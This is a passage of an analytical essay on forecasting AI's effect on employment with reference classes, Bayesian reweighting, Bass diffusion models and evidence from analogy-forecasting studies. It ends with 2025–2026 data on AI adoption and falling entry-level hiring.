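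The number of typists later fell too. According to FRED, the United States had 282,000 full-time word processors and typists in 2000, 114,000 in 2010 and 48,000 in 2025, a fall of 60 percent in the first ten years and 83 percent over all 25. The count is now small enough to vary widely from year to year, with a low of 23,000 in 2021. In a separate count, the Bureau of Labor Statistics projects a further fall from 40,400 to 26,500.

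| Occupation | Period | Change in employment |
|---|---|---|
| Telephone operators, women aged 16 to 25, in cities that switched to dialling | 1920–1940 | Down 50 to 80% |
| Full-time word processors and typists | 2000–2025 | Down 83% |
| Programmers and software developers together, full time | 2000–2019 | Up about 50% |

The first two rows show that "people have always said this, and it never happens" is false for office work. They do not prove that programmers are next, because both jobs consisted largely of one task, and a machine, or the person who used to need the typist, could do all of it.

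The width of a class also matters. Wyatt and Hecker (2006), in *Occupational changes during the 20th century*, found that professional, managerial, clerical, sales and service workers (excluding household servants) grew from a quarter of US employment in 1910 to three-quarters in 2000. The biggest losses were among farmers, labourers and servants. A forecaster who chose "office work" as the class would therefore expect growth, even though particular office jobs disappeared. Between 1972 and 1980, secretaries had one of the largest gains of any occupation, while stenographers and telephone operators had some of the largest losses.

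People who expect AI to replace office workers can make the same mistake in reverse. A list of weavers, horses, operators and typists has a displacement rate of 100 percent because it includes only groups that were displaced. Forecasters can avoid this by fixing the list before anyone knows the outcomes. Frey and Osborne came close to doing so, since they published their scores years before the period in which Broady and colleagues checked them. In that small check, 58 percent of the high-risk occupations and 50 percent of the low-risk ones shrank, compared with 0 and 100 percent in the hand-picked lists.

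### Putting weights on the classes

A forecaster who cannot decide between classes can average their base rates. In an example with invented numbers, the question is whether employment in an office occupation will fall by at least 20 percent within ten years. Such falls occurred in 5 percent of past scares about better tools, 20 percent of office occupations generally, and 60 percent of occupations whose central task a machine became able to do. With equal weights, the forecast is (5 + 20 + 60) / 3, or about 28 percent.

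Two years later, job adverts for beginners in the occupation have halved while employers elsewhere keep hiring. The forecaster estimates how likely this would have been if each class were the right guide, and gets 20, 30 and 60 percent. To get the new weights, the forecaster multiplies each starting weight by the matching likelihood and divides each product by the sum of all three.

| Class (invented figures) | Chance of a 20% fall | Starting weight | Likelihood of the news | Weight × likelihood | New weight |
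|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scares about better tools | 5% | 33.3% | 20% | 6.7% | 18% |
| Office occupations generally | 20% | 33.3% | 30% | 10.0% | 27% |
| Central task taken over | 60% | 33.3% | 60% | 20.0% | 55% |

The new forecast is 0.18 × 5 + 0.27 × 20 + 0.55 × 60, or about 39 percent. The rates within the classes have not changed. The forecast rose by 11 points only because the forecaster now thinks the occupation is more likely to belong with the typists.

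Few people start with equal weights, though. Suppose a sceptic gives the three classes 80, 15 and 5 percent, and an alarmed forecaster gives them 5, 15 and 80. The table shows their forecasts before the news, after it, and after much stronger evidence with likelihoods of 2, 10 and 60 percent.

| Starting weights | Before | After the news above | After more telling news instead |
|---|---|---|---|
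| Sceptic (80, 15, 5) | 10% | 15% | 36% |
| Equal | 28% | 39% | 53% |
| Alarmed (5, 15, 80) | 51% | 56% | 59% |

After the first piece of news, the sceptic and the alarmed forecaster are still 41 points apart. Both have updated correctly, and both can say that the evidence moved them only a little. The sceptic began by weighting the first class 16 times as heavily as the last, and the news was only three times as likely under the last. The stronger piece of news was 30 times as likely under the last class, so it outweighs the sceptic's starting view and cuts the gap to 23 points. Evidence should therefore override the choice of class when its likelihood differs between the classes by a larger factor than the starting weights do. Several weaker observations can do the same if they are independent. Five like the first would take the sceptic to 54 percent, but two job sites reporting the same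 drop in adverts count as one observation.

Forecasters who average across classes argue about the weights instead of which class is correct. Even equal weights depend on how finely someone divides the history. If a sceptic splits the scares into fourth-generation languages, program generators and offshoring, each with a rate of 5 percent, there are five classes and the equal-weight forecast falls from 28 to 19 percent. If an alarmed forecaster instead splits the displaced occupations into weavers, operators and typists, it rises to 41 percent. Dividing up a class can move the forecast about as far as two years of news.

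A sceptic may also dispute the likelihoods, saying that employers cut beginners' jobs because of high interest rates and that this was equally likely under all three classes, so the forecast should stay at 28 percent. Forecasters can limit such disputes by writing down the likelihoods before the figures come out, when they don't yet know which answer will suit them. The average can't go below 5 or above 60 percent whatever happens, so someone who thinks AI is unlike all three classes needs to add a fourth and defend its rate without past cases.

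A reader of Manheim's essay offered $100 to anyone who could solve the weighting problem. Manheim thought weights were better than nothing but doubted they were the answer. He preferred to start with a causal model and use past cases to fill in its numbers. For instance, someone who models Tesla's share price as a random walk needs only to know how much such shares usually move, so the exact choice of shares matters much less. The equivalent for programmers would be a model of how cheaper software affects jobs, with numbers from past price falls and the extra sales that followed each one, but those figures barely exist.

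## How well analogies have predicted technology adoption

Marketing researchers have tested forecasting by analogy far more often than people who study AI and jobs have. A company about to launch a product has no sales figures to extrapolate from, so its forecasters use the sales history of a similar, older product. A few years later, the new product's sales show how accurate the forecast was.

### The Bass model

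Many of these forecasts use a model that the marketing scholar Frank Bass published in 1969. It describes how a product spreads through a group of people who will all buy it sooner or later. Some buy because the product appeals to them, whatever anyone else does. Others buy because people around them already have it. Lilien, Rangaswamy and De Bruyn (2007), in *The Bass Model*, give the rule for the chance that someone without the product buys it now:

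chance of adopting now = *p* + *q* × (share of the group that already has it)

The coefficient *p* measures the pull of the product itself and *q* measures imitation. Suppose *p* is 0.03 and *q* is 0.38 a year.

- At launch nobody has the product, so people adopt it at a rate of 3 percent a year.
- Once a fifth of the group has it, the rate is 0.03 + 0.38 × 0.2, or 10.6 percent a year. That applies to the 80 percent who remain, so new buyers arrive at 8.5 percent of the group a year.
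- At the halfway point, 22 percent a year of the remaining half adopt, or 11 percent of the group.
- Once four-fifths have it, the rate has climbed to 33 percent, but so few people remain that new buyers are only 6.7 percent of the group.

Sales therefore rise and then fall. They peak after ln(*q*/*p*) / (*p* + *q*) years, which here is 2.54 / 0.41, or about 6.2 years. By then 46 percent of the group has bought.

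An analogy supplies *p* and *q*, and small differences in them matter. The second row of the table uses the values from Lilien and colleagues' example of a room temperature control unit.

| *p* | *q* | Years to peak sales | Share of the group with the product after 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.38 | 6.2 | 33% |
| 0.10 | 0.41 | 2.8 | 70% |
| 0.01 | 0.38 | 9.3 | 13% |

Forecasters also need the size of the market, because two products can spread at the same speed through markets of very different sizes. They usually get it from a survey or from managers' judgment.

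The method is also biased towards success. As Lilien and colleagues point out, researchers know little about the sales of products that failed, so nearly every available analogy is a product that people went on to buy. A forecaster who borrows its *p* and *q* therefore assumes that the new product will catch on.

### Satellite television

The method's best-known success is a 1992 forecast for DIRECTV, which planned to sell satellite television in the United States. Americans could already buy satellite dishes, but these were large and expensive. The new ones, which went on sale in 1994, were as small as 18 inches across, according to Chicago Booth's *Consumers and Their Satellite Dishes*. For a monthly fee, a household could get at least as many channels as cable offered.

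Bass and three co-authors forecast the number of subscribers over the first five years by combining an analogy with a survey that asked potential customers whether they intended to subscribe. To choose the analogy, they asked managers whether subscriptions would grow more like sales of colour televisions in the 1960s or like cable subscriptions in the 1980s, and the managers chose cable (Goodwin, Dyussekeneva and Meeran, 2013, *The use of analogies in forecasting the annual sales of new electronics products*). This was a sensible choice because cable had sold much the same thing to much the same households, also for a monthly fee, while a colour television was a single large purchase.

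In *DIRECTV* (2001), Bass and his co-authors compared the forecast with actual subscriptions from 1994 to 1999 and judged it "quite good". By 1999 DIRECTV had 6.3 million subscribers, and the three American satellite services together had 10.6 million, according to Satellite Today's *Bright Future for DBS* (2000).

This is good evidence that the method can work, but it is only one forecast, and the people who made it also assessed it. Goodwin and colleagues note that the assessment rests on only five observations. Companies and consultants also have little reason to publish their inaccurate forecasts.

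It is also unclear how much the analogy contributed. Time's *Cable Gets Dished*, written soon after the launch, reported that media analysts expected 8 to 10 million satellite customers by 2000, which was only slightly too low. But one analyst in the same article thought the dishes might take just 1 percent of cable's growth over five or six years. A good analogy would have let a forecaster choose correctly between these views.

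### Consumer electronics

Goodwin and colleagues ran a much harder test. They used an industry database of annual American sales of 97 kinds of electronic goods and divided it at 1995. They used 23 older products with usable histories, including colour televisions, fax machines and video recorders, to forecast the sales of 21 newer ones, such as digital cameras, DVD players and smartphones. To keep the test fair, they fitted *p* and *q* only to sales figures up to 1995.

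The researchers tried several ways of choosing analogies. In the most careful one, they scored every product on 13 features, such as whether it was portable, whether it was mainly for entertainment, and how many days someone on an average income would have to work to buy it. A computer then picked the older products most similar to each new one. They measured error as the average gap between forecast and actual annual sales, expressed as a percentage of the product's average annual sales.

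| Source of *p* and *q* | Average error |
|---|---|
| The new product's own sales, fitted afterwards | 13.7% |
| The best of the 23 analogies, picked with hindsight | 30.1% |
| All 23 analogies, averaged | 53.3% |
| The five most similar, averaged | 53.4% |
| A regression on product features | 53.8% |
| The three most similar, averaged with weights | 59.4% |
| The single most similar | 64.9% |
| One analogy picked at random | 69.3% |
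| Published averages for consumer electronics | 69.0% and 103.1% |

The first two rows are benchmarks that no forecaster could reach in practice. Every real method had an error above 50 percent, even though Goodwin and colleagues supplied each new product's eventual market size, which a company would have had to estimate. Other studies have found that companies' own forecasts of new products are about as inaccurate.

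Forecasts based on the single most similar product were little better than those based on one picked at random, and the difference was not statistically significant. Averaging the five most similar products helped much more, giving a better forecast than the single closest one for 15 of the 21 new products. For DVD players, the error was 113 percent with the closest match and 16 percent with the average of the closest five. When Goodwin and colleagues averaged analogies picked at random, the error fell quickly as they added the first five or six and barely changed after that.

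Averaging works because one product's sales history reflects accidents, such as a price war or a rival format, that partly cancel out across several products. It cannot remove an error that all the analogies share, and these shared one because imitation was considerably stronger among the newer products. Goodwin and colleagues suggest this may be because the internet made word of mouth more powerful. Their regression underestimated *q* by 0.26 on average. In the example above, raising *q* from 0.38 to 0.64 would bring peak sales forward from 6.2 years to 4.6.

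They also checked whether broad product groups make useful reference classes. Using published figures for 54 products in five groups, including farm equipment, medical equipment and household appliances, they found no significant difference in *p* or *q* between the groups after allowing for launch date, market size and length of record. A forecaster who looks up the average for "medical equipment" therefore learns little about how fast the next medical device will sell, and the same may be true of an average for "office software".

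### Forecasting from the first weeks

Forecasts improve greatly once a product has been on sale for a few months. Wright and Stern (2015), in *Forecasting New Product Trial with Analogous Series*, forecast what share of a market would try a new product at least once in its first year. They studied groceries, such as biscuits and mayonnaise, and drugs that British doctors had begun to prescribe.

Across 12 national launches, the share of households that had tried the product by week 13 averaged 31 percent of the share that had tried it by the end of the year. If 6 percent of households have tried a new biscuit after 13 weeks, this method's forecast for the year is 6 / 0.31, or about 19 percent.

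Wright and Stern then tested the same multipliers on 34 other drug launches. The forecasts for the rest of the year missed by 12 percent on average, compared with 20 percent for the best statistical model, even though the researchers had refitted that model to each drug. For the year-end figure, the errors were much closer, at 26 and 28 percent. With 26 weeks of data, the multipliers' year-end error was 13 percent.

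The choice of reference class still affected the forecast. Wright and Stern also had data from 19 launches in test markets, small cities where a manufacturer tries out a product under close control. In those launches, 60 percent of the year's buyers had already bought the product by week 13, because shops stocked it at once. A forecaster who used the test-market multiplier for the biscuit would have expected 10 percent of households to try it instead of 19.

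This is a very favourable case for analogy because the forecast is for one number, nine months ahead. Most of the information comes from the product's first weeks, and the analogies supply only the usual shape of the curve.

In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) used historical cost data for 53 technologies to forecast each one's later costs from its earlier trend. After they adjusted for how far ahead each forecast reached, the errors followed the same statistical distribution for all the technologies. A forecaster can therefore predict a technology's costs from its own trend and use the errors for the other 52 to estimate how wrong that prediction is likely to be.

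Wagenvoort (2026), in *A brief exploration of S-curves*, similarly based forecasts on 120 histories of growth in the use of technologies, some of them centuries old. When tested on past data, the forecasts were well calibrated, so their 90 percent ranges contained the outcome about 90 percent of the time. But the ranges can be very wide. The forecast for solar power in 2050 has a median of about 80 petawatt-hours a year and a 90 percent range of 13 to 470. Wagenvoort also found that standard methods of fitting an S-curve to early data tend to underestimate the final level, sometimes even when 30 percent of the curve is visible.

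Both the solar forecast and the Bass forecasts draw on technologies that succeeded. Wagenvoort kept only histories that covered a complete S-curve, which would have excluded any technology that stalled early.

### Structured analogies

Many forecasts by analogy cannot use the sales curve of an earlier product. Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, tested a more disciplined way to make such comparisons. Each expert lists past situations that resemble the new one, rates how similar each is, and matches its outcome to one of the possible outcomes of the new situation. Someone else then derives the forecast from these answers, so the expert cannot adjust it at the end.

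Experts predicted what the parties to eight conflicts would decide. Those who didn't use the analogy method were right 32 percent of the time, little better than chance. Accuracy was 46 percent with the method, and 60 percent among experts who used it, could think of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one.

The first gain, of 14 points, is the best measure of the method's effect, because the 60 percent figure applies to a selected group. People with direct experience of a similar conflict might have forecast better than the others by any method. Wharton Magazine's *How to Decide U.S. Policy in Iran, North Korea, Egypt, Libya*, which Green and Armstrong wrote themselves, omits this qualification and says only that structured analogies were correct for 60 percent of predictions.

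Conflicts are also easier to forecast in one respect, because the experts chose from a short list of possible decisions, while someone forecasting employment has to predict a quantity. Direct experience was associated with the best results, but few people have direct experience of an occupation that a machine took over.

Green and Armstrong later applied the procedure to what they called the alarm over man-made global warming. They asked experts with differing views to suggest earlier alarms, and kept the 26 that had predicted catastrophe from human activity, had the backing of scientists, politicians and the media, and came with calls for strong action. They coded each by how accurate the original prediction had been and whether government action had helped, and planned to use a fixed rule to turn the codes into a forecast.

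In *An interesting but flawed attempt to apply general forecasting principles*, the statistician Andrew Gelman thought the general approach appealing but the execution badly flawed. He looked at the two cases he knew something about. One was the fear that power lines cause cancer, which Green and Armstrong had coded as the reverse of the truth. Gelman said the evidence pointed to no effect, so the right code was zero.

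The other was radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses and that Gelman had studied for years. Green and Armstrong gave it the same code, as though radon in the home prevented cancer, although most researchers think it causes several thousand extra cancers a year in the United States. They also coded government action on radon as harmful, but Gelman thought most people would say it had saved lives at a reasonable cost.

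He also doubted that radon or power lines belonged on the list, because the harm from either has a clear upper limit, whereas people who worry about global warming fear flooded countries and cities. One of his readers pointed out that none of the 26 predictions was coded as "accurate".

The procedure did not prevent this, because it applies only after someone has chosen and coded the cases. The word "alarm" probably caused much of the problem, since people rarely remember a warning as an alarm once it has proved right. A list of "programmer-replacement scares" has the same problem, and recording similarity ratings for each scare would not fix it.

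### Regrouping transit projects

Construction forecasters have the large reference classes that Green and Armstrong lacked, and their results are correspondingly better. Britain made reference class forecasting compulsory for major public projects in 2003. *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, a study of 107 major projects, found that the average cost overrun was 38 percent before the method was introduced and 5 percent afterwards.

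The budgets became much closer to what the projects cost, which is what matters for judging forecasts, though the projects did not necessarily get cheaper. If a railway costs £138 million against a budget of £100 million, raising the budget to £131 million cuts the overrun to 5 percent without saving any money. Other changes in how Britain managed its projects may have contributed to the smaller overruns.

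Even here, the forecast depends on how forecasters group the projects. Planners normally sort transit lines by administrative type, such as light rail, metro or heavy rail. In *Reference Class Forecasting Depends on How You Define “Similar”* (2026), a researcher describes his own study, in which he regrouped American transit projects by their physical features. He gave a clustering program each project's track length, number of stations, share of track underground and rolling stock, but withheld costs and delays so that the outcomes could not influence the grouping.

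The new groups had different distributions of cost overruns and delays from the old ones, so the amount a planner should add to a budget also changed, though the account does not include the size of that change. A difference between two groupings does not show which one forecasts better. That would require testing both on projects that neither had used. He recommends that planners justify their definition of similarity and publish how the budget would change under other definitions.

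Disputes over reference classes are milder in transit forecasting, because everyone agrees on what a kilometre of tunnel is and there are completed projects to classify. Forecasters of AI and jobs have no such agreed unit and no completed cases.

### Scoring technology forecasts in bulk

Some researchers have collected hundreds of old forecasts, by analogy and otherwise, and checked how many came true. In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) examined nine features of each forecast and found that only two made a significant difference to accuracy. Forecasts that used a quantitative method did better than those that didn't, and short-range forecasts did better than long-range ones. Experts' predictions came true eventually more often than any others, but quantitative methods were best at predicting when. Predicted dates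 were as likely to be too early as too late.

This last finding matters for people who correct AI forecasts by adding years to them. The predictions of self-driving car promoters were far too early, but technology forecasts in general have not been.

Carie Mullins, who had worked on that study, then led a larger one, *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018), which covered only forecasts of ten years or more. It drew on 16 documents from the 1960s to 2000, including a United Nations study of the world economy led by Wassily Leontief, who later compared workers with horses. Mullins's team extracted 769 forecasts and could check 435 of them.

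A forecast counted as a success if its error was no more than 30 percent of the predicted interval, so a 1990 forecast for 2000 could be off by up to three years in either direction. The 2016 bet on driverless taxis in ten cities would fail this test because Waymo reached its tenth city a few months after the margin ended.

All the methods beat uninformed guessing, and forecasts that extended trends beat expert opinion. Of the six subjects, the economy had the least accurate forecasts. Mullins's team also tried and failed to build a model that could predict which forecasts would succeed.

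The scoring rules separated capability from adoption, which forecasts of AI often conflate. A prediction that flying cars would exist by 2010 counted as true because someone had built one, but a prediction that they would be commonplace by then did not.

Computing has been unusually predictable by these measures. Fye and colleagues found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, though they could not explain why from their data. *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) reports a panel's ratings of 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had called very likely in 1967. The panel judged that fewer than half had arrived by 2000, but about 80 percent of those in computing and communications had.

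Both results are mostly about what computers would be able to do, so they are a reason to take forecasts of AI's capabilities fairly seriously. They give much less support to forecasts about jobs, which fall in the field Mullins found hardest to predict.

### How far AI and jobs meet the conditions

Analogies have worked best when forecasters had many past cases, predicted one narrow outcome, and the new product's buyers were like those in the past cases. Wright and Stern's forecasts for groceries and drugs met all three conditions. The DIRECTV forecast had only one main analogy, cable, but the two services had very similar buyers. Forecasts for consumer electronics had plenty of cases and a narrow outcome, but were less accurate because buyers' behaviour had changed between the old products and the new.

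Forecasts of how many firms will buy AI tools meet the conditions fairly well, since companies have bought many earlier kinds of software. A forecaster could average five or six of those histories instead of arguing over which one is closest. Few people seem to have done so. According to *Toward a new AI winter?* (2026), only a limited number of studies model the spread of AI quantitatively. One of these studies, of a single American higher education institution, found that adoption was 2.34 times as fast as the usual benchmarks. If that is typical, forecasts based on older software would underestimate how fast AI spreads, as forecasts based on older electronics did for later products.

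Adoption also needs a careful definition. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* tracks people's own reports of using generative AI separately from firms' use of it in production, and the two can change at different rates. The Bass model treats adoption as yes or no, so a firm whose staff sometimes ask a chatbot to shorten an email counts the same as one whose AI agents do the bookkeeping, although only the second is likely to need fewer bookkeepers.

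Forecasts of jobs are further from meeting the conditions. The DIRECTV forecasters were counting satellite subscriptions directly. To get from AI purchases to jobs, a forecaster also has to know how much work each purchase replaces and how customers respond to lower prices, and the errors multiply. If 60 percent of firms adopt an AI tool and each then needs 20 percent less labour, the total need for labour falls by 12 percent. If both figures could be wrong by half in either direction, which is about the error that Goodwin and colleagues found for sales alone, the fall could be anywhere from 3 to 27 percent. Rising demand could then turn any of these falls into an increase.

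Alan Blinder's offshoring index had the same weakness. Its scores predicted quite well which work people would do from home, a narrow outcome close to what he had measured, but not which occupations would grow.

One precedent for lost office jobs comes close to meeting all three conditions. AT&T replaced its telephone operators city by city over two decades, with the same kind of machine and the same kind of worker each time. Someone in 1930 could have made a good forecast for the remaining cities by using those that had already switched as a reference class. A forecaster today could try the same with AI, using the firms or countries that adopt it first in a given occupation to forecast what happens in the others.

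The first adopters of AI may be unusual, though, since firms that expect to save the most labour have the most reason to start early. There may also be less time to learn from them, because a new AI model spreads much faster than new telephone exchanges did.

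## What the job and adoption data of 2025 and 2026 say about each class

Generative AI has been in wide use for about four years, long enough to check who uses it and what has happened to their jobs. Hardly anyone who relies on a precedent wrote down what it implied for late 2026, so the implications in the table are inferred from how each precedent turned out.

| Precedent | Adoption by late 2026 | Jobs by late 2026 |
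|---|---|---|
| Offshoring | Firms hand over some of the work that could go and keep the rest with their own staff | Exposed occupations grow about as fast as others, apart from a few routine ones |
| Programming languages | Professionals and amateurs both take up the new tools | More people make software, but fewer do nothing except write code |
| Self-driving cars | Systems that work alone arrive late and still need people behind them | Almost no effect |
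| Electricity and computers | Many firms try AI, but few reorganise around it | Too small to see in national figures |
| AI's own trend | Fast take-up, with agents doing long tasks alone | Losses begin in office work, beginners first |

All five classes are compatible with steady total employment so far. Their predictions differ on how fast AI spreads and who loses work, so evidence on those two questions is the most useful.

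### How fast AI has spread

The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming run a quarterly survey of generative AI use in the United States. The share of employed adults who used it for their job rose from 33 percent in mid-2024 to 45 percent in the second quarter of 2026. In *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, Esposito and Zhang (2026) compare these figures with records for three older technologies, dating each from its first usable product.

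| Technology | First usable product | Where it stood some years later |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Niagara power line, 1896 | A tenth of factory power after 8 years |
| Personal computers | Apple II and its rivals, 1977 | 25% of workers after 7 years |
| Internet | Commercial opening, 1995 | 42% of workers after 6 years |
| Generative AI | OpenAI's GPT-2 model, 2019 | 45% of workers after 7 years |

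By this count, AI has spread about as fast as the internet and much faster than the personal computer, which took 16 years to reach 46 percent of workers. But few people outside research used GPT-2, and most first encountered the technology through ChatGPT in November 2022. Another forecaster might count from the scientific breakthrough instead. The next table shows how many years each technology took to reach roughly 45 percent of workers (46 percent for computers, 42 percent for the internet) under three rules for choosing the start date.

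| Count from | Personal computers | Internet | Generative AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The breakthrough | 22 (microprocessor, 1971) | 18 (1983) | 13.5 (AlexNet, 2012) |
| The first usable product | 16 (1977) | 6 (1995) | 7 (GPT-2, 2019) |
| The first mass-market success | 12 (IBM PC, 1981) | 6 (1995) | 3.5 (ChatGPT, 2022) |

AlexNet was the image-recognition program that set off the current boom in neural networks. Fink and colleagues date the internet's invention to 1983, and the other two rows use the date of its commercial opening.

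Depending on the starting date, AI has therefore spread between 1.6 and 3.4 times as fast as the personal computer, and either slightly more slowly than the internet or nearly twice as fast. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* repeats the usual claim that AI has spread faster than both, but the lead over both is clear only when counted from ChatGPT's release. The measured speed of electricity's spread depends just as much on the starting date. Counted from the opening of Edison's New York power station in 1882, electricity took 22 years to reach a tenth of factory power, rather than 8.

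For a forecast about office jobs, the ChatGPT date seems the better choice. GPT-2 could not do office paperwork, while Apple II owners could run a spreadsheet by 1979. But AI spread quickly partly because people already owned phones and computers. The internet had a similar advantage, so it is probably the closest match of the three for adoption.

Firms have adopted AI more slowly than their staff. The Census Bureau found that 3.7 percent of American employers were using AI to produce goods or services in September 2023, and 10 percent in October 2025. In November 2025 it began asking about AI use in any part of the business, and the share was 17 percent. By October 2026 it was 24 percent. The jump in November 2025 comes from the new question, so the figures before and after it don't form a single series.

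These surveys also count light and heavy users alike. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) reports a late 2024 survey of Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations. Where employers encouraged AI use, paid for a chatbot and offered training, 93 percent of workers had used one at work, but only 28 percent did so every day and 19 percent said it saved them more than an hour a day.

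The figures are evidence against a simple version of the electricity precedent, in which adoption itself takes decades. They are less informative about Narayanan and Kapoor's version, in which people try AI quickly but organisations change slowly. They hardly test the self-driving precedent, which concerns removing the driver, because someone who asks a chatbot to improve a report is still involved in the work.

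### Total employment

The largest payroll study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), finds no general loss of jobs. It uses records from ADP, which runs payrolls for other firms, to follow the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026. The sample includes 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers, with occupations sorted into five groups by AI exposure. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment rose by about 6 percent overall and by about 4 percent in the most exposed group. The sample excludes firms that closed, so both figures are probably too high, and the difference between them is more informative than either.

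Esposito and Zhang looked for job losses in government records of workplaces that opened, grew, shrank or closed in 72 industries. Up to early 2026, industries more exposed to language models did not clearly differ from others in their sector. An industry one standard deviation more exposed than average lost 1.1 points more employment at existing workplaces, with a standard error of 1.9. This difference could easily be chance, but a true difference of four points would also fit the data.

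Martha Gimbel and colleagues at Yale's Budget Lab asked whether the mix of occupations was changing unusually fast. If clerks fell from 10 to 8 percent of all workers and nurses rose from 5 to 7 percent, for example, the mix would shift by two points. They compared the months since ChatGPT's release with the years when personal computers and the internet arrived, according to Workplace Insight's *Yale study finds little evidence that AI is taking people’s jobs*. In October 2025 they found that the mix was changing slightly faster than before, but that the faster change had begun before AI tools spread, according to beSpacific's *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025). None of their measures of AI exposure or use had a visible connection with employment or unemployment. A later analysis by the lab also found no spike in job losses, as Traders Union's *U.S. labor market sees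 limited AI job disruption, Yale analysis finds* reports. Comparing the mix of occupations would miss a firm that stopped hiring junior accountants and kept its senior ones, because accountants would still make up about the same share of workers.

People who compare AI with past false alarms can cite all of this. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, adds research by the investment firm Vanguard, which found that the 100 or so occupations most exposed to AI had faster job growth and larger real pay rises than other occupations. Vanguard's result and ADP's differ in direction, but neither looks like a collapse.

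The Burning Glass Institute, which studies the job market, and the group RAISE US gave a gloomier figure in November 2026. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports the two groups' finding that the United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if the growth of 2005 to 2019 had continued. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The report attributes the gap to people firms never hired, not to layoffs.

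The 1.5 million missing jobs are measured against a trend, so the number depends on the choice of reference class, which here is the same occupations before the pandemic. A trend line starting in 2010, just after a deep recession, would probably rise faster and give more missing jobs. Someone who thought office work had already reached its natural share of the economy would draw a flatter line and find fewer.

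The report names two other possible causes, higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom. Over-hiring can explain a fall from an unusually high level, but a correction alone should bring employment back to near its old path, and it is now 4.5 percent below that path. Firms may have overcorrected, or higher interest rates may have held back new projects and the hiring for them. Built In's *The Job Market Might Be a Mess, But Don’t Blame AI* (2025) reports that the Yale analysis, a joint project with Brookings, also named tariffs, immigration policy and the number of graduates as possible factors.

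Finance, insurance, information, and professional and business services produce over 40 percent of American GDP and are still growing, but they have been losing jobs since late 2022, according to the Burning Glass Institute's *Rough time for office workers* (2026). If AI caused the gain in output per worker, that would suggest demand for office services is not growing fast enough to keep everyone employed, unlike in the programming precedent. But output per worker also rises when firms shed surplus staff after a hiring boom, even without new technology.

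### Fewer jobs for beginners

The clearest change is among people starting their careers. In the ADP records, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups of occupations between November 2022 and June 2026, while it grew by about 10 percent in the three least exposed groups. Young people's employment in the most exposed jobs is therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the least exposed (89 percent of its starting level instead of 110). Workers with more experience show no comparable gap. The gap among young workers arose mostly because firms hired fewer of them, not because firms dismissed them, and base pay has hardly changed.

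The declines are concentrated in occupations where people hand whole tasks to AI, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues identified from Anthropic's records of how people use Claude. Employment is flat or rising in occupations where people mostly work through tasks with the model. The researchers suggest that AI is good at what textbooks and manuals contain, which is much of what a new graduate knows, and worse at what people learn on the job.

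Online job adverts show the same trend. Esposito and Zhang report that Revelio Labs, which tracks professional profiles and adverts, found a gap of 20 percent for the youngest workers by August 2026, and 7 percent for workers of all ages in the most exposed occupations. Irwin and Brown report that in the year to June 2026, the entry-level share of job adverts was 3 to 8 percent below its recent average in industries that use AI widely, and almost unchanged in the economy as a whole.

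A relative gap like this can exaggerate the harm, because a young person who switches to a less exposed job shrinks one group and enlarges the other. For example, if exposed jobs and other jobs would each have employed 100 young workers, but five people choose other jobs over exposed ones, the groups become 95 and 105. The gap is then 9.5 percent, though everyone has work. Some switching has probably happened. But the total number of 22- to 25-year-olds in the ADP sample fell by about 2 percent while every older group grew, so switching does not explain the whole gap.

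### Other explanations for the missing beginners

Interest rates rose sharply the year ChatGPT appeared. In their February 2026 note *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that the occupations most exposed to AI are on average less sensitive to interest rates. Construction, for instance, is very sensitive to rates and barely exposed to AI. Young workers in the most exposed jobs lost ground whether or not their occupation was sensitive to rates, and the gap has kept widening since rates peaked. But the sensitivity figures cover workers of all ages, so they would not show whether firms cut beginners first when borrowing gets expensive.

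Over-hiring seems to explain less of the decline. By November 2022, young workers in exposed jobs had already returned to roughly their pre-pandemic position relative to others, and they have since fallen below it. But the two groups also diverged at times before ChatGPT, particularly around the pandemic, so their paths may differ for reasons unrelated to AI.

The timing also suggests that something other than AI began the decline. When the researchers compare young people within the same firm in the same month, which removes the effect of firm-wide cuts, exposed jobs clearly fall behind only from 2024, so AI is unlikely to have caused much of the drop in 2023. The study's earlier headline figures of 13 and 16 percent came from these within-firm estimates. The estimates became more sensitive to the choice of method after the team improved its data in 2026, and the headline figure, now 19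 percent, uses the simpler comparison. Reading the three figures as one rising series would therefore overstate the change. On the current measure, the gap grew from 15 percent in July 2025 to 19 percent.

Two further weaknesses are harder to resolve. The gap is smaller between occupations with similar levels of education. That could mean graduates are having a bad few years for reasons other than AI, or that AI is mainly reducing employment in graduate jobs. The gap is also larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, a summary by the same authors, traces most of that difference to the education, health care and public administration sectors.

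*The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) examines remote work as a factor that studies of AI and junior hiring may have left out. Remote work is a plausible alternative explanation because trainees are harder to teach at a distance, and jobs that are easy to do from home are often also highly exposed to AI. Blinder's offshoring index had a similar overlap with remote work, since it picked out the jobs that went remote. Brynjolfsson and colleagues controlled for remote work using Lambert and Schindler's data, and the gap remained.

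The Danish study poses a more serious problem for the AI explanation because it records which employers use AI, whereas ADP's data show only how exposed each occupation is. *AI and jobs*, a review by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), obscures this difference by describing the American result as a fall in junior hiring at companies adopting AI. Humlum and Vestergaard linked the survey answers of 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces to Danish tax records up to December 2024 and compared how chatbot users and non-users fared before and after the tools arrived.

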